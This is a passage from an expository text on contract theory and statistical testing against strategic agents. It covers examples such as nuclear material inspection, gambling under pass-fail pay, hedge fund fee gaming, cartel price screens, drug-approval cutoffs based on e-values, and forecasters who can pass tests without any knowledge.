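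The last two rows are close. An inspector who thinks the operator might be unable to spread the loss could reasonably accept 0.61 in the worst case to gain four points against a loss in a single period. The sum does better than the ellipse in every column, so there is no similar reason to choose the ellipse.

### Waiting until the end

The sum is available only after the last period, so an operator who diverts material in January stays undetected until December. Avenhaus and colleagues describe this as a conflict between detecting diversion with high probability and detecting it quickly. They study a compromise in which the inspector checks the running total after every period and raises an alarm as soon as it passes a threshold.

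In the two-period example, equal thresholds of 1.92 keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. If the operator takes both units in period 1, the inspector has a 53% chance of detecting it immediately and a 70% chance by the end. If the operator waits until period 2, the chance of detection is only 54%. The early check reduces the guarantee from 64% to 54% because it uses part of the false-alarm allowance before an operator who waits has taken anything. If only the guarantee matters, the best thresholds put the whole allowance on the final check, which makes the test the plain sum again.

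Avenhaus and Zamir add a penalty for late detection to the inspector's payoff and let the operator abandon a diversion halfway. In the solutions they compute, the operator either complies or follows a single diversion plan, and never abandons that plan. In one set of calculations, the operator loses twice as much from detection as it gains from a successful diversion. When the late-detection penalty for a full early diversion rises from 5% to 60% of the inspector's loss from a missed diversion, the inspector almost halves the threshold for an early alarm. The operator responds by taking 32% of the material in the first period instead of 50%. The false-alarm rate rises only from 8% to 11%, and the rate of missed diversions stays near 60%.

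*Sequential Methods to Detect Material Losses* (1988) combines the two aims by minimising the largest expected amount that the operator can divert. Its basic solution is for a constant rate of diversion, but an operator who knows the test can vary the rate.

### The total and the possible deviations

The guarantee holds only for a particular total diversion. Avenhaus and Zamir assume a critical mass, below which a diversion is useless to the operator and harmless to everyone else. In the example, an operator who is content with one unit instead of two is detected with a probability of only 0.26. The test stays the same, but the inspector can't say how much protection it gives without knowing how much the operator needs.

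The set of possible deviations matters even more. If the operator has to take all the material in one period, the natural way to hide is to pick the period at random. Avenhaus proves that the sum still gives the best guarantee among weighted sums of the balances. Curved rejection regions can do better, as the 0.68 in the table shows, but he could not write down the best one explicitly, even for two periods.

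A set that leaves out something the operator can do is more dangerous. Suppose the operator removes two units in period 1, uses them, and puts them back in period 2. The sum of the balances then has a mean of zero, so the inspector raises an alarm 5% of the time, as often as for an honest operator. The difference X₁ − X₂ would show this borrowing but is useless against a removal split evenly between the two periods. Avenhaus and colleagues also assume that the operator doesn't falsify the accounting data. An operator who can overstate the closing inventory by two units can take two units at any time without changing the expected sum.

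## What if the agent can change the spread of its results?

The plant operator chooses when to take material but can't change the size of the measurement errors. Other agents can control both the average and the spread of their results. A fund manager can buy riskier assets, and a salesperson can pursue one huge order instead of many small ones. Whether an agent gains from a wider spread depends on how the payment varies with the result.

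### Gambling against a pass mark

If the average result is normally distributed around θ with standard deviation s, the agent passes a mark of τ with probability Φ((θ − τ)/s). A larger s moves the fraction towards zero and the probability towards one half, which raises the chance of passing for an agent with θ below τ and lowers it for an agent with θ above τ.

In the earlier example with 100 observations, the company wants an effort of 1, sets the pass mark at 0.796 and pays a bonus worth 2. The average has a standard deviation of 0.1. An idle worker with an average result of 0 has almost no chance of passing, but raising the standard deviation to 1 increases that chance to 21%. For a worker at effort 1, the same change lowers the chance of passing from 98% to 58%.

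Symmetric noise never raises the idle worker's chance of passing above one half, but a lopsided gamble can. Suppose a gamble adds 1 to every result with probability 0.9 and otherwise subtracts 9 from every result, so its average effect is zero. A worker paid to write responses, for example, might use an untested program to draft all of them. When the gamble succeeds, the worker passes as often as an honest one, so the overall chance of passing is 0.9 × 97.9%, or about 88%. That is worth 1.76 to the worker, compared with 1.46 for honest effort after subtracting its cost.

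The gamble works because all the results share it. A worker who gambled separately on each of the 100 items would pass only about 0.3% of the time, because the wins and losses would mostly cancel. More data doesn't protect the company, because a shared gamble doesn't average out. With 10,000 observations and the mark at 0.970, the shared gamble is worth 1.80 and honest effort is worth 1.50.

A worker above the mark has the opposite motive. If this worker can halve the noise in each result, perhaps by sticking to familiar formulas, they can also keep a smaller safety margin. Their optimal effort falls to about 0.92, and their pass rate rises to 99%.

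### Payments that leave nothing to gain

The graded payments from the earlier comparison do better. The table shows the worker's expected payoff after subtracting the cost of effort and excluding base pay. All amounts are in units of the worker's utility, so they already account for any dislike of risk.

| Payment | Effort 1 | Idle | Idle, with the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-fail, bonus of 2 | 1.46 | 0 | 1.76 |
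| Two per unit, up to a result of 1 | 1.42 | 0 | −0.07 |
| One per unit (linear) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| One per unit, but never below zero | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.90 |

Under the linear payment, the gamble wins 1 nine times in ten and loses 9 once, so on average it gains nothing. Under the payment with a ceiling, it loses slightly on average. Both results depend on the worker bearing losses in full. In the last row, the company can't pay less than zero, so the worker no longer bears the loss of 9 and gambling again pays more than honest work.

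In *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent*, Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2020) work out the best contract to offer an agent who can freely add any noise that leaves the average result unchanged. In their main model, the agent sees how the work has turned out before deciding whether to gamble, like a chief executive who knows that the quarter will miss its target. The agent gambles wherever its utility from pay is convex in the result (the curve bends upwards), because a gamble between a higher and a lower result is then worth more to it than the result in between.

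The most an agent can get this way is the **concave closure** of the contract, which is, for each result x, the highest expected utility from any mixture of two results that average x. The agent can secure the concave closure of any contract the monitor writes, so the monitor may as well offer it directly. Doing so removes the gambling, and it also raises the monitor's profit if either side is risk-averse. The resulting condition is that utility must never be convex in the result, which Barron and colleagues call the no-gaming constraint.

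The pass-fail contract gives the worker little incentive to exert effort once gambling is possible. If the worst possible result is −9, the concave closure is a straight line from −9 to about 1.07, just safely past the mark, and is nearly flat afterwards. The line rises by almost 2 over a distance of about 10, so an extra unit of effort earns only 0.2. The worker's best plan is therefore to exert an effort of 0.2, rather than the 1 the company designed the contract for, and take a gamble that succeeds 91% of the time. This plan gives the worker a payoff of 1.80.

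### When the best contract is a straight line

Suppose the agent is risk-neutral and the monitor can't set pay below some floor. If the agent couldn't gamble, the monitor would want to pay only for the very highest results, since those are the strongest evidence of effort. That contract is sharply convex, so the no-gaming constraint rules it out. Barron and colleagues prove that a linear contract is then optimal.

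They compare any concave contract with a linear contract that has the same lowest payment and leaves the agent equally well off. The linear contract pays less for low results and more for high ones, which encourages more effort and makes the monitor's income steadier. They reach the same conclusion for risk-neutral parties when the agent gambles before seeing any results, as the idle worker does.

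Linear pay can still be expensive. Pay has to start rising from the worst result the agent can produce, or the agent will gamble below the starting point. If the worst result is −9 and pay can't fall below zero, a company that pays one per unit gives an honest worker 10 on average for effort that costs the worker 0.5. If a unit of result is worth 1 to the company, no positive rate of pay is worthwhile. Barron and colleagues find that the best level of effort to ask for falls towards zero as the worst possible result gets worse. A monitor that can cap the damage, for example by refusing drafts from untested programs, may therefore gain more from doing so than from any change in pay.

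If the agent is risk-averse, pay need not be linear in the result. The monitor can use Holmstrom's formula unchanged if the agent's utility from pay, plotted against the result, never bends upwards. Where it does, the monitor replaces that stretch with a straight line on which the costs and benefits of pay balance on average, though not at every result. Barron and colleagues call this ironing. With normal noise and constant relative risk aversion, the curve bends upwards if that risk aversion is below one half. The earlier square-root worker is the borderline case, with utility exactly linear in the result, so the constraint does not reduce the company's profit.

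The no-gaming constraint also loosens if gambling is costly to the agent. When that cost equals the variance of the gamble and the parties are risk-neutral, the best contract pays a linear function of the result plus the result squared. Pay then curves upwards as much as it can without making gambles worthwhile.

An agent can change the spread of its results over time without taking risk. Suppose a company pays by the month on a fixed schedule, and a salesperson can choose when to book sales. Two average months give the same total as a good month followed by a bad one, so choosing between them is equivalent to choosing a gamble. Barron and colleagues cite evidence that salespeople on convex pay bunch their sales, while executives who would suffer from missing a target smooth their earnings. The company could avoid the problem by paying only on the total, but many firms keep one schedule for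 a quarter or a year.

### When the monitor doesn't know what the agent can do

The monitor can use the no-gaming constraint only if it knows that the agent's hidden options are gambles. Carroll (2015) assumes much less in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*. The monitor knows some of the agent's possible actions, suspects that others exist, and ranks contracts by their worst-case performance. Both sides are risk-neutral and the agent can't pay fines. Carroll proves that a linear contract is optimal under these assumptions.

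Suppose a company pays an agent a quarter of whatever the output is worth, and knows of one way of working that produces $200 on average and costs the agent $10 in effort. That option leaves the agent $40 on average. If the agent chooses something else, it must be worth at least $40 to them, so their pay must average at least $40 and the output at least $160. The company is therefore guaranteed at least $120 on average. A pass-fail bonus doesn't tie pay to the value of the output in this way, so an agent who expects $40 from one may be producing a great deal or, like the idle gambler, nothing.

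The size of the share still matters. With these numbers, a share of about 22% gives the best guarantee, $120.56.

*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) reaches a similar result for agents with several tasks, when the monitor knows the average result of each action but not its distribution. The harmful distributions can be as simple as the idle worker's. If results lie between zero and some maximum, a gamble between those two extremes can have any average in between. Such gambles don't hurt a monitor who pays linearly, because the average payment then depends only on the average result. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) also uses this property of linear payments in its proof.

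*Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) shows that a monitor can improve on Carroll's guarantee by drawing the agent's share at random. The monitor still draws from linear contracts, and *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) proves that the best random scheme does too.

These guarantees protect the monitor against actions the agent may not be able to take. If the company knows that a worker can only do the inspection or skip it, and can't gamble, the lenient pass mark that Frick and colleagues recommend costs far less than a linear contract. A monitor should give up that saving only if it has reason to think its list of the agent's options is incomplete.

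### Fund managers and hidden losses

Hedge funds commonly charge "two and twenty", a yearly fee of 2% of the fund plus 20% of the returns above a benchmark. Investors see audited gains and losses but often not the trades behind them. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows how a manager with no skill can exploit this.

Suppose the manager of a $100 million fund wants to beat the benchmark by 10%. If we ignore interest, the manager can try this by selling options for $10 million that pay out $110 million if some unlikely market event happens. The fund now holds $110 million, enough to cover the payout. There is at least a 1/1.1 chance, or about 91%, that the event doesn't happen and the fund gains 10%. Otherwise it loses everything. The trade creates no value on average, but until the event happens, the manager's record is identical to that of one who really does earn an extra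 10% a year.

The chance of surviving ten such years is 38.6%. With a risk-free rate of 5%, Foster and Young estimate that the skilled manager earns over $80 million in fees and the mimic somewhat over $40 million in expectation. They calculate each year's fee as 4.4% of the fund's value at the end of the year, but under two and twenty it is 4.4% of the value at the start. Correcting this gives about $74 million for the skilled manager and $42 million for the mimic, so the mimic earns a little over half as much.

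Paying the bonus only after ten years barely helps. A fund that survives has grown to $352 million, and its manager collects a bonus of $43.3 million. Because the fund may crash first, the expected bonus is $16.7 million. Foster and Young mistakenly call the $43.3 million the expected bonus. Yearly management fees add a total of about $24 million in expectation, so the mimic still expects to make about $41 million. Paying bonuses only when the fund passes its previous peak doesn't help either, since the mimic's fund rises every year until it crashes.

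Foster and Young then consider a penalty. Suppose the manager must deposit $10 million and forfeits it if the fund crashes. A skilled manager could instead invest that money independently and turn it into $25.9 million, measured relative to the benchmark, so they will accept the job only if the fee exceeds $15.9 million. The mimic has a 38.6% chance of earning the fee and a 61.4% chance of losing the deposit, so they break even at the same fee. Any contract of this kind that keeps out the risk-neutral mimic therefore also keeps out the skilled manager.

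This limits what linear pay can do. A fee that takes 20% of gains and charges 20% of losses leaves the mimic with nothing on average, as in the labelling example. But the manager has to deposit enough in advance to cover the possible charges, and a skilled manager would earn just as much by investing that deposit independently. Linear pay removes the gain from gambling for a manager already hired, but it doesn't help investors attract skilled managers and turn away the rest. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) concludes that no payment scheme based only on returns can do that, and recommends that managers disclose their positions and strategies.

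A very risk-averse mimic might be deterred, though Foster and Young point out that one person could run several such funds with independent gambles. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) studies skilled managers who take hidden tail risks to look better than they are. It proposes long contracts in which the payment dates shift with the manager's cumulative performance. These contracts are meant to discourage gambling by managers who could trade honestly, which is easier than keeping out people who have no honest strategy.

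Investors may want to rank managers even if they can't base pay on the ranking. *Portfolio performance manipulation and manipulation-proof performance measures* (Ingersoll, Spiegel and colleagues, 2007) shows that managers can game popular measures even when trading costs are high. It also characterises a measure that managers can't game, which resembles the average of a power utility function over the fund's past returns.

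As an example, a year's score could be −1 divided by the fund's growth factor relative to the benchmark. Matching the benchmark then scores −1. A fund that beats the benchmark by 5% with probability 0.9 and trails it by 45% otherwise matches it on average, but its expected score is −1.04. A year in which the fund loses everything scores minus infinity. The score can fall without limit but a manager's pay can't, which helps explain how Foster and Young's impossibility result for fees can hold alongside a measure that resists manipulation. Gambling can't raise the expected score under such a measure, but a mimic who hasn't crashed yet still has an excellent score because investors see only the results of past years.

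### When steady results look suspicious

Sometimes the monitor tests the spread itself. *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues, 2005) compares the weekly prices that a US military purchasing centre in Philadelphia paid for frozen perch before and after an investigation broke up a cartel that had rigged the bids.

| Price per pound | Cartel | Competition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
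| Mean | $3.544 | $2.97 | −16.2% |
| Standard deviation | $0.078 | $0.283 | +263% |
| Standard deviation divided by mean | 0.022 | 0.095 | +332% |

The standard deviation of the cost of fresh perch also rose, but by only 52%. In theory, a cartel may hold prices steady because its members find price changes hard to coordinate, or because they pass on only part of their cost changes to avoid making customers suspicious. An agency can measure variation from prices alone, but to judge the price level it needs to know costs, which it rarely does.

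Abrantes-Metz and colleagues then looked for groups of neighbouring gasoline stations in Louisville with unusually steady and high prices between 1996 and 2002, and found none. The ratio in the bottom row of the table rose more than fourfold when the perch cartel collapsed, but the highest ratio at any Louisville station was only about one and a half times the lowest. They accept that the stations may have been competing or that the screen may have missed a cartel. They derived the pattern from a single cartel in another industry, so the search can't show which is true. Steady prices can also occur without collusion, for example where an oil company sets the prices of its own stations centrally.

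A cartel that knows about the screen can add noise to its prices. The perch cartel could have kept its whole overcharge of 57 cents a pound and still matched the relative price variation seen under competition by adding random price changes with a standard deviation of about 33 cents. In slides on the same screen, Abrantes-Metz and colleagues list "costly to avoid, even if screen known" among the features of a good screen. They argue that this screen has that feature because cartels find price changes costly to make and coordinate. That is plausible, since random changes make it harder for members to tell whether someone is cheating, but the perch data can't show how large the cost is.

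*Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) presents suggestive evidence that cartels adapt to screening. Regulators often flag auctions with closely spaced bids, so a cartel might tell its members to keep their bids apart. In Japanese procurement auctions, bids very close to the winning bid are unusually rare. Competition doesn't explain this gap in the bids, because a winner with no rival bid just above its own could have charged more and still won. The gap is larger in auctions with high winning bids, and it was larger before an industry was investigated than after.

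### Tests that honest firms pass

A known screen may even help a cartel. In an example by Ortner and colleagues, firms with no costs bid repeatedly for contracts, and the lowest bid wins. If there are two firms and both bid the maximum price, each wins half the time. A firm that undercuts the other is certain to win that contract, but it starts a price war that reduces profits to zero. If the firms value profit in the next auction less than half as much as the same profit now, undercutting pays and the cartel can't survive.

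Suppose a regulator announces that it will investigate every firm if the winning bid jumps from one level to another, which is a common sign that a cartel has formed or collapsed. A firm that undercuts its cartel partners then starts a price war, which makes the winning bid jump, and the firm faces a penalty along with the others. If the penalty is large enough, no firm undercuts, so the test helps sustain the cartel by adding a punishment that the cartel couldn't have imposed itself.

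Ortner and colleagues avoid this with **asymptotically safe tests**. They call a firm competitive if each of its bids is its best choice for that auction, given how the others bid. A test is safe if a competitive firm's probability of passing approaches one as data accumulate. This must hold for any costs and information that the regulator thinks the firms could have, even if all the other firms collude. A firm that leaves the cartel and bids competitively will then almost certainly pass, so the cartel can't use the investigation to threaten it.

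Their main result is that safe tests don't significantly enlarge the set of collusive schemes a cartel can sustain, and do almost no harm to competitive firms. A regulator that uses them therefore loses little compared with not testing, even if cartels adapt fully, and it can gain. When firms know each other's costs, the most profitable collusion uses nearly tied bids. A test for too many close bids is safe if preparing a bid costs anything, because a competitive firm wouldn't keep paying to bid just above a winner it expects to lose to. At some levels of patience, firms facing this test can't sustain any collusive scheme.

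If the cartel responds by spacing out its bids, the regulator can test for missing close bids, which is also a safe test. A cartel can't escape these tests by adding arbitrary noise, as it could with a screen for steady prices, because its bids have to look like each firm's best choice.

The guarantee for honest firms holds only in large samples and only if the true environment is among those the regulator considered. A regulator that wants to protect honest firms in more environments has to accept more patterns as innocent, which gives a careful cartel more ways to avoid detection.

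## How should the cutoff be set when the agent has private knowledge?

In the earlier drug-approval example, the developer has private knowledge of how well its drug works, gained from laboratory results and early trials, whereas cartels and fund managers hide what they do. The regulator's cutoff affects whether the developer runs the large trial needed for approval.

### The cost-reward limit

Suppose a trial costs C, approval is worth R to the developer, and a drug that doesn't work passes with probability α, the false-approval rate. A developer that knows its drug is worthless collects αR on average by running the trial, and pays C. It applies if αR exceeds C. To keep it away, the regulator must set

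α ≤ C/R

If the trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion, the limit on the false-positive rate is 0.05. At a rate of 0.06, a developer could make $10 million on average by testing a drug it knows is worthless. Tetenov derived this limit in 2016, and later work on the subject starts from it.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) shows how the reward for passing a test affects who takes it. In its example, a $10 million trial passes 5% of worthless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a developer who knows its drug is worthless would lose $5 million on average by applying, so it doesn't apply, and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same developer gains $40 million on average and applies. If there are twenty worthless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the drugs approved by the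 same trial then don't work. Cutting the false-approval rate to 0.5% would make applying with a worthless drug unprofitable again.

### Contracts made of e-values

A pass mark is only one way to reward evidence. Bates and colleagues let the regulator grant a license that caps the developer's profit at f(Z), where Z is the trial result. The developer picks f from a menu of functions before the trial. To keep out all developers with worthless drugs, the average of f(Z) for a worthless drug must be at most C for every f on the menu.

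Dividing by C turns this condition into a definition from statistics. An **e-value** is a number computed from the data that is never negative and has an average of at most one when the null hypothesis is true. Here the null hypothesis is that the drug doesn't work, so a menu keeps out worthless drugs exactly when every license on it is C times an e-value. Large e-values are evidence against the null hypothesis, since a worthless drug produces an e-value of 20 or more at most one time in twenty. The likelihood ratio of an effective drug to a worthless one is an e-value, because its average for a worthless drug is exactly one. We can also think of the trial as a bet in which the developer stakes C and gets back C times the e-value, which gives no profit on average unless the drug works.

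The regulator may not know what share of developers have worthless drugs. Bates and colleagues prove that a menu gives the regulator the best possible worst case if and only if it keeps out every developer with a worthless drug. If testing worthless drugs were profitable, the regulator would do harm on average whenever nearly all developers had one, whereas making it unprofitable ensures that the regulator can do no harm on average, whatever the share. But a regulator that never approved anything would also meet this standard, and Bates and colleagues call the result coarse.

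Their second theorem implies that the regulator should offer every license that is C times an e-value if the public benefit of an effective drug rises linearly with the developer's license. Only developers with effective drugs accept, and the license that earns them the most also benefits the public most.

Suppose a developer can choose freely from this menu, the trial costs $50 million, and the market can yield at most $1 billion. The trial result is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 for a worthless drug and 2.5 for this one. On average, a license proportional to the likelihood ratio would bring in about $659 million, while a license for the full $1 billion if the result exceeds 1.645, and for nothing otherwise, would bring in $804 million.

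A worthless drug may earn the developer at most $50 million on average. Each dollar of license after a given result counts toward that limit in proportion to the result's probability for a worthless drug, and adds to the developer's expected earnings in proportion to its probability for the effective one. The developer therefore claims the full $1 billion after the results with the highest likelihood ratios, until it reaches the limit. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, this is a likelihood ratio test with a false-approval rate of C/R. The developer thus chooses the usual pass-fail approval from a much larger menu.

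### The limit applied to drug approval

Bates and colleagues compare the limit with three simplified versions of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. They assume the trials cost $50 million in total. The last three columns show the developer's average gain from testing a placebo.

| Condition for approval | Chance that a placebo passes | If approval is worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
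|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial with a stricter cutoff | 0.5% | −$45 million | 0 | +$450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.9% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The third rule is looser than the FDA's usual practice, though the agency approved aducanumab after one trial that was statistically significant and one that was not. Trial costs are uncertain. One estimate of the average is $255 million, which would make the break-even profits about five times as high. Bates and colleagues use a low figure because a bluffing developer would prefer small, cheap trials.

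The estimate of the reward is less certain than the estimate of the cost. The limit depends on how much an ineffective drug would earn after approval. Such a drug would probably disappoint doctors and patients long before it had earned $100 billion, so the right-hand columns likely exaggerate the temptation. The risk shown in the bottom row still matters, because some analysts have proposed cutoffs as lenient as 30% for some classes of drug without accounting for the ineffective drugs that such a cutoff would attract.

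### Developers who aren't sure

So far the developer has known for certain whether its drug works, but in practice it has only an opinion. With the 5% cutoff and the drug from the earlier example, a developer that thinks its drug has a 99% chance of being worthless expects to collect $57.5 million, of which $8 million comes from the 1% chance that the drug works. The total exceeds the cost of the trial, so the developer applies. If such developers' opinions are accurate, 86% of the approvals they win go to worthless drugs. Setting the cutoff at the limit C/R therefore deters only developers that are certain their drug is worthless.

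Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, work backwards from the decision to apply. Let β be the probability that an effective drug passes. A developer that cares only about its average profit applies only if it thinks the drug is worthless with a probability of at most (βR − C)/((β − α)R). This caps the share of approved drugs that don't work:

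share of worthless drugs among approvals ≤ (αR/C) · (βR − C)/((β − α)R)

The main theorem extends the bound to risk-averse developers and uncertain rewards. The bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because for any cutoff some belief meets it exactly. At α = C/R the bound is 100% and therefore useless. With a cutoff of 1% in the example, β falls to 57%. Developers then apply if they put the chance that their drug is worthless at 93% or less, and at most 19% of approvals are false.

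Shi and colleagues also derive which cutoffs protect the regulator in the worst case. If approving a worthless drug does as much harm as approving an effective one does good, the bound must be at most one half. In the example, this requires a cutoff of about 2.6%, roughly half of C/R.

A small change in the cutoff can bring in a new group of applicants. In one simulation, a trial costs 10 and approval pays 25. One developer in ten believes their drug has a 30% chance of being worthless, and the others believe theirs has an 80% chance. When the cutoff is just below 0.32, only the more optimistic developers apply, and about 16% of the approved drugs are worthless. Just above 0.32, the others apply too, and the share rises to nearly 60%.

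Risk aversion helps the regulator, but mainly with small companies. Suppose a company has $20 million, a trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $100 million. If the company has a relative risk aversion of 0.7, the highest value in these simulations, it won't test a worthless drug unless the false-approval rate exceeds 22%, compared with 10% for a company indifferent to risk. With $2 billion and the same risk aversion, its threshold would be 10.2%. But if the regulator underestimates companies' risk aversion, it may set a cutoff so strict that none of them applies, however good their drugs.

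### When developers choose the size of the trial

Hossain and colleagues also let the developer choose the number of patients, and they assume that a trial has a fixed cost plus a cost per patient. Their main result concerns a critical p-value α̂, the cutoff at which the developer of a drug exactly as good as the existing treatment breaks even.

With a cutoff below α̂, no developer of an inferior drug applies, so there are no false approvals. Raising the cutoff toward α̂ only reduces the number of effective drugs that fail or never enter a trial. The best cutoff is therefore never below α̂, whatever the mix of drugs and however the regulator weighs false approvals against lost effective drugs. Above α̂, the regulator loses fewer effective drugs but starts to approve inferior ones.

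Hossain and colleagues find α̂ by numerical search, but it also follows directly from their model. A drug that is exactly as good as the existing treatment passes with probability α, whatever the size of the trial. Its developer would therefore run the smallest trial the regulator accepts, and α̂ is the cost of that trial divided by R. The cost-reward limit therefore still holds when the cost is that of the smallest acceptable trial.

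A more lenient cutoff may lead developers to run smaller trials, which by itself makes an effective drug less likely to pass. Hossain and colleagues prove that in their model this never outweighs the direct benefit of the easier test. The failure rate among drugs in trials can still rise, because drugs only slightly better than the existing treatment now enter and often fail. A regulator that looked only at submitted drugs might then conclude that the more lenient cutoff had made things worse, even though fewer good drugs were going unapproved.

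Hossain and colleagues estimated α̂ from rough public figures for three classes of drug. For heart drugs, the median fixed cost is $141 million and the median revenue is $3.56 billion. If the smallest acceptable trial had 300 patients at about $130,000 each, α̂ would be 0.051. They conclude that the common cutoff of 0.05 is about right for drugs with median revenue, and too strict for effective drugs that earn less. For a cancer drug with revenue of $5 billion, they put α̂ between 0.1 and 0.2.

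This match with 0.05 is weaker evidence than it looks. Under a rule that requires two successful trials, a worthless drug passes far less often than one time in twenty, as the FDA table shows. The median fixed cost of $648 million also includes research and development. For a cancer drug worth $10 billion, that cost gives a limit of 6.5%, whereas the $50 million that Bates and colleagues assume gives 0.5%. A developer deciding whether to run the final trial has already paid for the research and will ignore that expense, so the lower limit applies to that decision. The higher limit applies to the decision to begin development, when the developer knows much less about whether the drug will work.

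### Letting developers pick their own cutoff

If a regulator knew how confident each developer was in its drug, it would give confident developers a lenient test and doubtful ones a strict test. But the regulator can't just ask, because every developer would claim to be confident. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* solves this with a menu of contracts, each with its own cutoff, entry fee and reward.

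Suppose optimists put the chance that a drug is worthless at 30% and pessimists put it at 80%. An effective drug has the same effect as before, and approval pays $100 million under both contracts.

| Contract | Cutoff | Entry fee | Optimist's average profit | Pessimist's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10% | $41 million | $24.2 million | −$15.2 million |
| Strict | 0.5% | $9 million | $24.0 million | $0.8 million |

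Each developer does best with the contract meant for it. If the developers' opinions are accurate, fewer than 5% of the approved drugs in each group are ineffective. Offering only the strict contract would also keep that share below 5%, but effective drugs from optimists would pass 47% of the time instead of 89%.

The main theorem describes every menu that sorts developers in this way. Under any one contract, a developer's average profit falls in a straight line as the probability that its drug is worthless rises. Each developer picks the contract whose line is highest at its own probability, so the best available profit forms a decreasing, convex (upward-bending) curve. Conversely, any decreasing, strictly convex curve that never goes below zero corresponds to a menu that makes developers reveal their probabilities. With such a menu, the regulator does as well statistically as if it already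 knew them.

Sorting developers can also cost almost nothing. In the table, the optimist gains only $0.2 million from having the lenient contract available, and in theory the regulator can make this extra profit as small as it likes. But the regulator must be able to set fees and rewards as well as cutoffs. The FDA doesn't control drug prices or profits, and when the reward is fixed, the regulator has much less freedom in designing the menu. The paper's examples are synthetic, so they can't show how well real developers would sort themselves.

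### When the developer can stop at any time

A developer that checks its results after every patient could also pass an ordinary significance test by waiting for a lucky streak and stopping as soon as the p-value fell below 0.05. With enough patients, any worthless drug would eventually pass this way.

Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, look for contracts under which no developer with a worthless drug can profit on average, whatever its stopping rule. They prove that a contract that pays the reward at the end has this property if and only if the reward divided by the entry cost is an **e-process**. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is an e-value no matter when the developer stops. The standard example is the accumulated likelihood ratio.

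The regulator may instead pay in instalments, for example by opening part of the market on interim evidence. For a worthless drug, an e-process that starts at one has a probability of at most 1/a of ever reaching a level a. A payment of r when it first reaches that level therefore costs at most r/a on average, and the regulator must keep the sum of these amounts within the entry cost. If entry costs $50 million, the regulator could pay $1 billion when the evidence first reaches 20, which corresponds to the 5% limit but holds under any stopping rule. Alternatively, it could pay $50 million at 2 and another $500 million at 20, since each payment uses $25 million of the $50 million.

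Chugg and colleagues then simulate how a developer with a good product should play. Each observation is a success with probability 0.7, compared with at most 0.5 for a worthless product. Before each observation, the developer chooses how much the result will change the evidence. In the long run, the evidence grows fastest if a success multiplies it by 1.4 and a failure by 0.6, which are the likelihood ratios for 0.7 against 0.5. A patient developer that always uses these multipliers earns at least 98% of the best achievable amount. A developer that discounts rewards by 10% per round earns only 63% with them when most of the budget goes to the highest milestone. In that case, a fixed rule that accounts for impatience bets more aggressively and earns 87%.

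In the model, the developer pays once, at entry. Adding a cost for each patient would make bluffing even less attractive, so the protection against worthless drugs would remain, but some developers of effective drugs might also stay out.

### Passing without knowing anything

A drug maker's claims about a worthless drug don't change the data the drug produces. A forecaster has more freedom, because the forecast itself is part of what the tester checks. Suppose a weather forecaster claims to know the probability of every possible sequence of wet and dry days. One check is calibration, which requires rain on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%, and likewise for every other percentage. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) recounts Foster and Vohra's 1998 proof that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass this test by choosing forecasts with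 a suitable random device, whatever the sequence of wet and dry days.

Sandroni showed in 2003 that the problem goes far beyond calibration. Suppose a test uses a finite number of observations and passes a forecaster who announces the true probabilities with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the truth is. An ignorant forecaster can then pass it too. The reason is a minimax argument:

- Imagine an opponent who draws the sequence of outcomes from some distribution Q. If the forecaster knew Q, announcing it would pass with probability at least 1 − ε, because the test accepts the truth.
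- The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every Q.
- With finitely many sequences, the minimax theorem allows the order of moves to be reversed. Some random mixture of forecasts, chosen without knowing Q, does practically as well against every sequence.

The material inspector's safe statistic rests on the same theorem, but here it helps the party under test.

*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives a simple example of the trick. The tester compares the forecast with a benchmark and passes the forecaster if the forecast gave the observed sequence a higher probability than the benchmark did. Suppose the data are ten coin flips and the benchmark is a fair coin, which gives each of the 1,024 sequences a probability of 1/1,024. The forecaster picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible, and gives each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. This forecast beats the benchmark on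 every sequence except the excluded one, so the forecaster fails only one time in 1,024.

Penalties don't solve the problem. If an ignorant forecaster can pass 95% of the time, the penalty for failing must be more than nineteen times the reward for passing to keep that forecaster away. That penalty would also keep away a true expert with the same pass rate.

Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test that passes forecasts from the true process and that no method of choosing forecasts at random can pass on every sequence of data, but in its basic form it needs an infinite amount of data. *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) had shown that such a test must also use what the forecaster would have predicted after data that haven't occurred. Even then, given any finite list of processes that might produce the data, an ignorant forecaster can choose forecasts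 at random that will very probably pass if one of those processes is the true one.

### Restricting the theories

The impossibility result assumes that the test must pass the true theory, whatever it is. Scientists seldom need a test that general, and Pomatto lets the tester rule out some theories in advance. A forecaster must then announce a theory from an agreed set, such as the theories that describe a coin with a fixed bias. The set is testable if some test that uses a finite amount of data meets two conditions. It must almost always pass experts, and for every strategy an ignorant forecaster could use, the set must contain at least one theory under which that strategy almost always fails.

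Pomatto's test compares the forecaster with an imaginary Bayesian who assigns probabilities to the allowed theories and predicts with their weighted average. The forecaster passes if the forecast gave the data a higher probability than the Bayesian's prediction did.

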